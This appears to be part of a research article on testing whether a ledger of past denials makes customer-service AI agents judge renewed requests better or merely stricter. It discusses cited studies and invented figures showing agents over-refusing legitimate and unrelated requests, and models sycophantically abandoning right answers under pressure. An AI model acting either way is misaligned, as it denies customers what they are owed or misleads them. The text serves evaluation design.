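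Testers can use unrelated requests to measure spillover, but they need to compare the results with runs that have the same refusals in the transcript and no ledger. Most of these requests can have an obvious right answer, as the receipt request does. For less obvious cases, *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, uses a model judge when checks on policy and authorisation are inconclusive. The judge labels each response as an unnecessary refusal, a justified refusal or no refusal.

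*PersonaChatBench* (2026) could supply some scenarios. It has 132 customer-service cases with handwritten correct outcomes, and its simulated customers react to refusals in different ways. In 12 cases, the customer misremembers a fact and the company's record contradicts their account. In five, the right action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing. Testers need to check a company's policy for rules that make insistence matter before they label it as irrelevant.

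### What each arm isolates

An arm is one set-up of the agent, and every arm should face the same scenarios with the same model, policy and tools. Six arms would separate the likely causes of any change:

| Arm | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| No ledger | The starting point for the other arms |
| Placebo text of equal length | Against no ledger: the effect of a longer prompt |
| Bare list of denials | Against the placebo: the effect of seeing past denials |
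| Denials with reasons | Against the bare list: the effect of the reasons |
| Denials with reasons and reopening conditions | Against reasons alone: the effect of stating what would change the answer |
| Policy gate alone | Against no ledger: what code achieves without any added text |

The placebo could be the airline's baggage rules, with the same position and rank as the ledger. Like the irrelevant note in Zhu's experiment, it shows whether extra text alone has an effect. The three ledger texts differ in length, so testers should pad the shorter ones with neutral text.

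The bare list matters because a simple instruction can have unexpected effects. In *SWAY* (2026), telling models not to be sycophantic made Llama agree with users more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and became more likely to disagree than without the instruction. If a list of denials also made an agent more contrary, the hold rate would rise and the reopening rate would fall.

The gate acts only on tool calls, so testers should score promises made in words separately. An extra arm with both a gate and a full ledger would show whether the two work better together.

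In the first experiment, people should write the entries by hand and include errors only on purpose. Otherwise a bad result could come from the software that fills the ledger, and the test would not show how agents respond to a good ledger. A second experiment can use the live software and count the missing and invented entries.

### Better judgement or a stricter agent

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make uncertain yes-or-no decisions, separates the two possibilities. Let H be the reopening rate, and let F be the share of groundless requests that the agent grants, which is one minus the hold rate. Then:

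d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, higher rates give positive numbers, and lower rates give negative ones. Discrimination, d′, measures how well the agent tells legitimate requests from groundless ones. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the agent is to grant requests of either kind, and is higher for stricter agents.

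The figures below are invented to show how this works:

| | No ledger | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold rate | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Reopening rate (H) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Groundless requests granted (F) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| z(H) | 0.524 | −0.253 |
| z(F) | −0.842 | −1.645 |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.95 |

d′ has hardly moved, while the criterion has risen sharply, so the agent has become stricter with everyone but no better at recognising a good case. A test that measured only the hold rate would show this as a 15-point improvement. Judgement would have improved if the ledger had raised the hold rate to 0.95 and left the reopening rate at 0.70, because d′ would then have risen to 2.17.

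One study gives some reason to expect the worse result. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. Some prompts named a priority vaguely, some gave explicit conditions, and some also said what to do when in doubt. The models were more willing to refuse when the prompt was more detailed, but their average d′ stayed about the same, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. The criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36. A lower criterion means a stricter model here because the study counts refusing as the positive response. The study did not test agents with tools or a conversation history, so applying its results to a ledger is an inference.

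The formulas assume that the evidence for legitimate and groundless requests follows two normal curves with equal spread. Real decisions may not fit this assumption, and d′ can shift a little even when only the criterion should. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a text was written by AI after being told what share of the texts were AI-written. After excluding comparisons in which the models gave nearly the same answer every time, 14 remained. Changing the stated share reliably moved the criterion in all 14 and d′ in three. Testers should therefore publish both raw rates and an interval for d′.

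A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite. The usual correction, which Gupta and Tanwisuth apply, adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. If an agent granted none of 200 groundless requests, F would be 0.5 ÷ 201, or about 0.0025.

### When a stricter agent makes fewer mistakes

A stricter agent may still suit a company whose renewed requests are mostly groundless. Let p be the share that are legitimate, and suppose that a wrong refusal costs as much as a wrong grant. With the invented figures, the error rates are:

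No ledger: 0.20(1 − p) + 0.30p

Ledger: 0.05(1 − p) + 0.60p

The ledger prevents errors on 15% of groundless requests and adds errors on 30% of legitimate ones. It therefore reduces total errors only if 0.15(1 − p) is greater than 0.30p. This simplifies to 0.15 > 0.45p, so p must be below one third. For 1,000 renewed requests, the totals are:

| Legitimate requests | Errors without a ledger | Errors with a ledger |
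|---|---|---|
| 100 | 210 | 105 |
| 333 | about 233 | about 233 |
| 500 | 250 | 325 |

The threshold drops to 20% if wrongly refusing a customer costs twice as much as wrongly paying one, and rises to 60% if a wrong payment costs three times as much as a wrong refusal. A test with equal numbers of legitimate and groundless requests can measure the two rates, but a company has to combine them with its own value of p.

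*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) derives the same kind of rule for challenging a model's answers. If a challenge makes the model correct a share c of its wrong answers and abandon a share k of its right ones (c is not the criterion here), it raises accuracy only when the model's initial accuracy is below c ÷ (c + k). On one set of science questions, OLMo-2 7B corrected 36.8% of its wrong answers and abandoned 12.8% of its right ones, so the break-even accuracy was 74.2%. The model started above that, at 76.6%, so the challenge lowered its score by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

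### Measuring good and bad changes of mind

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, calls a change of verdict corrective if it moves towards the right answer and corrupting if it moves away. Nine models judged content, for example as safe or unsafe, and were then challenged up to ten times. Of the changes that followed, 56% to 63% were corrupting when the challenges were scripted, and 70% were when another model adapted its arguments to the conversation. Only three of 60 combinations of dataset, rating scale and pressure had significantly more corrective changes than corrupting ones.

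These shares partly reflect how often the judges were right to begin with. If a judge starts with 80% of its yes-or-no verdicts correct and changes right and wrong ones at the same rate, 80% of the changes will be corrupting. For only 60% to be corrupting, it would have to change its wrong verdicts at about 2.7 times the rate of its right ones. The results show that pressure usually lowered accuracy, but they don't show that the judges were worse at recognising a mistake than at defending a correct verdict. *PARROT* (2025) reports that the earlier benchmark SycEval found mostly changes from wrong to right. The hold rate and reopening rate avoid this problem because each covers only one kind of request.

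Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, made the case for two-sided measurement earlier. They trained models on trivia dialogues to resist wrong challenges, to accept right corrections, or to do both, which they call persuasion-balanced training. They then tested the models on equal numbers of each case. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were:

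| Extra training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training badly damaged the model's ability to accept corrections and didn't make it better at keeping right answers. Results varied widely between runs, and some of the models refused to answer at all.

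The results for the smaller Mistral-7B resemble the invented ledger example. After resist-only training, the model kept 64.7% of its right answers, up from 25.3%, but accepted only 22.4% of right corrections, down from 65.6%. By the formulas, these averages give a d′ of −0.26 before training and −0.38 after, while the criterion rises from −0.53 to 0.57. The model became much more stubborn but no better at telling good challenges from bad. Balanced training did improve discrimination, raising d′ for Llama-3.1-70B from about 0.41 to 1.34.

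Later studies have had mixed success in improving both resistance to pressure and acceptance of valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task, it gave way 32.9 points less often, but its rate of correcting errors after seeing evidence fell by about 50 points. They also trained four small models for both goals, but the two did not improve together in 7 of 16 model-dataset combinations.

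Lee got a similar result by altering a model's internal activations. One setting stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning right answers, which it had done 6.1% of the time, but also cut its corrections from 13.8% to 1.5% and left its accuracy unchanged. Unlike these methods, a ledger leaves the model's weights and activations alone. But the results show that an attempt to make a model firmer can easily also stop it from correcting mistakes.

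### How many conversations to run

To detect a rise in the hold rate from 0.80 to 0.90, a test needs about 200 scenarios per arm. This assumes 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and the usual 5% significance level. The standard approximation for comparing two independent proportions gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 196

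The reopening rate needs its own sample-size calculation. At 80% power, detecting a fall from 0.70 to 0.40 takes about 40 scenarios per arm, but detecting a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 takes about 350. With 200 per arm, the smallest fall a test can reliably detect is about 13 points. A company could therefore announce a better hold rate and overlook a harmful drop in the reopening rate because its test was too small to detect it.

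Making several comparisons also increases the chance of a false alarm. Comparing five arms with the no-ledger arm, and dividing the 5% significance level among the five comparisons to correct for this, raises the required number from about 200 to about 290. However, every arm uses the same scenarios, so an analysis that compares results scenario by scenario may need fewer.

Testers should run each scenario several times, because a model's decisions vary, and report pass^k, which measures how often the agent gets a scenario right in all k runs. They should not count four runs of one scenario as four independent scenarios because, as *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, points out, treating repeated samples as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

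Suppose testers run 200 scenarios four times each, the hold rate is 0.80, and results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The 800 conversations then carry as much information as 320 independent ones (800 ÷ [1 + 3 × 0.5]). The 95% interval is about ±4.4 points, compared with ±2.8 if testers wrongly treat all 800 as independent. If a customer insists three times in one conversation, testers should give the conversation one score and count it as held only if the agent denies the request every time. To calculate an interval, they can resample whole scenarios, keeping all the runs of each together.

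Testing six arms on 200 scenarios, with the two main versions and four runs of each combination, takes 9,600 conversations. A team with a smaller budget could start with only three arms (no ledger, the placebo and the full ledger), which would halve that number.

### Checking the customers and the judges

Simulated customers are cheap but may be too polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the models were more cooperative and pushed back less when something went wrong. A ledger tested only on simulated customers could therefore appear to work better than it would with real ones. Results also depend on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice changed agents' success rates on retail tasks by up to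 9 points, nearly as much as the 10-point improvement the test is meant to detect.

Testers should use scripted messages for the main comparison, then repeat it with at least two simulators and a smaller group of people. They should also check the transcripts, because a simulated customer that is only supposed to insist might add a made-up claim, such as a cancelled flight.

The pressure also needs to be realistic. In *Jagged Judges*, repeating the same mild challenge had almost no further effect after the second turn, while an adaptive persuader kept changing verdicts through all ten turns. The scenarios should include ordinary cases as well as difficult ones. On one dataset, verdicts under scripted pressure changed 5 to 13 points less often in an unfiltered sample than in the borderline cases the researchers had selected.

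The agent needs enough tokens to reconsider a refusal. In one of Lee's tests, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers when replies were limited to 96 tokens and 43.2% when the limit was 1,024. Under a tight limit, an agent could keep refusing because it can't work through the new facts, and testers could mistake this for an effect of the ledger.

Code can score most outcomes by checking whether the agent changed the booking correctly. Asking the agent whether it would grant a refund is a poor substitute. Dong and colleagues found that a preference for the word "No" largely explained the apparent reluctance of four of 16 models.

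A model judge may be needed to identify promises made in words, and people should check a sample of its labels. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, a human rater agreed with the automated labels on 72 of 105 responses (68.6%). A judge that mistakes polite refusals for promises would lower the hold rate in every arm. If it makes this mistake more often when an agent gives reasons, it could also create a false difference between arms, so it should not know which arm a reply came from. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a useful rule that such judges should first identify the policy that applies, then decide whether persuasion led the agent to break it.

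### What to monitor in deployment

Live conversations aren't labeled with the correct decision, so a company can't calculate the hold rate or reopening rate from its logs alone. People need to review a random sample of renewed requests without seeing the agent's decision. The sample can also be used to estimate p, the share of renewed requests that are legitimate, which determines whether a stricter agent reduces errors. A separate sample should cover customers who accepted the first refusal.

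The samples have to be fairly large. If reviewers find five mistakes in 100 denials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. If they find 25 mistakes in 500 denials, the range narrows to about 3% to 7%.

Software can track several warning signs between reviews:

- how often a confirmed reopening condition leads to a fresh decision, and how long this takes
- how often an entry in force conflicts with the company's current records
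- how often supervisors overturn denials that the agent passes to them
- how often the agent refuses unrelated requests after one denial, compared with several
- how often it promises something in words that an entry denies.

If supervisors overturn more denials, the agent may have hardened, or it may have begun to transfer only the difficult cases. Customers with several denials may make more unreasonable requests, so a higher refusal rate among them doesn't prove spillover. Where it is safe, the company can hide the ledger in a small random share of conversations and keep the policy gate on in all of them. The two groups will then have similar customers, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the ledger.

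The company should rerun the full two-sided test whenever it changes the model, the policy or the wording of the ledger. It should also add each confirmed mistake from live use to the test as a new pair of scenarios. For example, if the agent wrongly refused a passenger whose second flight was cancelled, one scenario would keep the cancellation and the other would have both flights running.
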